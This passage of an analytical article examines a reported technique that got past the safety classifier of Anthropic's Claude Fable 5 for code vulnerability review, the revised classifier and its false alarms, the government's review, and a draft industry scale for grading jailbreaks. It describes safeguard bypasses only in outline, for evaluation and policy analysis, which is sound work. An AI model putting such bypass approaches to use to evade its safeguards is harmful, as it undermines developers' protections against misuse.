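These comparisons support Anthropic's claim that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, but they are weaker evidence about the technique itself. Less capable models could find the flaws in that code, but the same kind of request might get more from Fable 5 on code with flaws that those models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its most powerful models, but it doesn't describe any tests on harder code.

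The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a revised classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle reworded versions of the technique. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so their result applies to the revised safeguards, not to those at launch.

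Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. It is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the block does little to stop users from finding them. The block mainly prevents users from getting help from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 couldn't provide.

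The government has said much less in public. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted passage doesn't mention the bypass or false alarms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, the suspension must have been based on something other than their overall strength.

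### A classifier error or a disputed policy

Whether the original classifier made a mistake depends on which rule defines the correct label. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models to make it harder for attackers to reach the harmful requests beyond it. Anthropic describes the reported behaviour as a borderline case that the safeguards were meant to block, although it was routine defensive work.

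The classifier passed a request that it should have flagged as within the margin, but that didn't pose the harm the margin exists to prevent. A developer who counted such cases as misses would report a lower recall than one who didn't, even if the classifier gave the same verdicts. We can't tell which rule the government applied, because neither the order, as Anthropic describes it, nor Lutnick's post includes one.

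One reason to block such requests is that a list of a program's flaws helps attackers exploit them, just as it helps the owner repair them. A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish an attacker from an owner who sends the same request. If one in 10,000 people who ask for a certain kind of code review is an attacker, blocking that request would stop 9,999 legitimate users for every attacker, and more training on text wouldn't improve the ratio. Checking who the user is could improve it, which is why Anthropic can offer Mythos 5 to approved organisations with fewer restrictions.

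Anthropic faced a similar choice in biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company says it expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Constantin reported that Anthropic later relaxed those safeguards. A developer can therefore change which requests it permits without having found any error in the classifier.

The leaderboard avoids most of these disputes because Timm and colleagues tried to remove any request with a plausible harmless purpose, although their expert reviewers still disagreed about some requests about chemistry and explosives. The test would not have included a request for ordinary code repair, so a model with no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard could still have the weakness that Amazon's researchers reported.

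Companies are trying to agree on how serious different bypasses are. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. The system's most important criterion is how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Fable 5 bypass would score zero on this criterion. A zero means that developers should handle the bypass through their ordinary procedures, though it may still be harmful.

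This approach makes the severity of a bypass depend on facts outside the conversation. A jailbreak that offers something new today may offer nothing new next year, once other models can do the same. If developers also used this criterion to decide what their classifiers should block, the correct label for the same text could change over time, which is concept shift. The criterion also makes each company's standard depend partly on its competitors. If one capable model is easy to jailbreak, a bypass that gets the same help from a better-protected model would receive a lower rating, because attackers could already get that help elsewhere.
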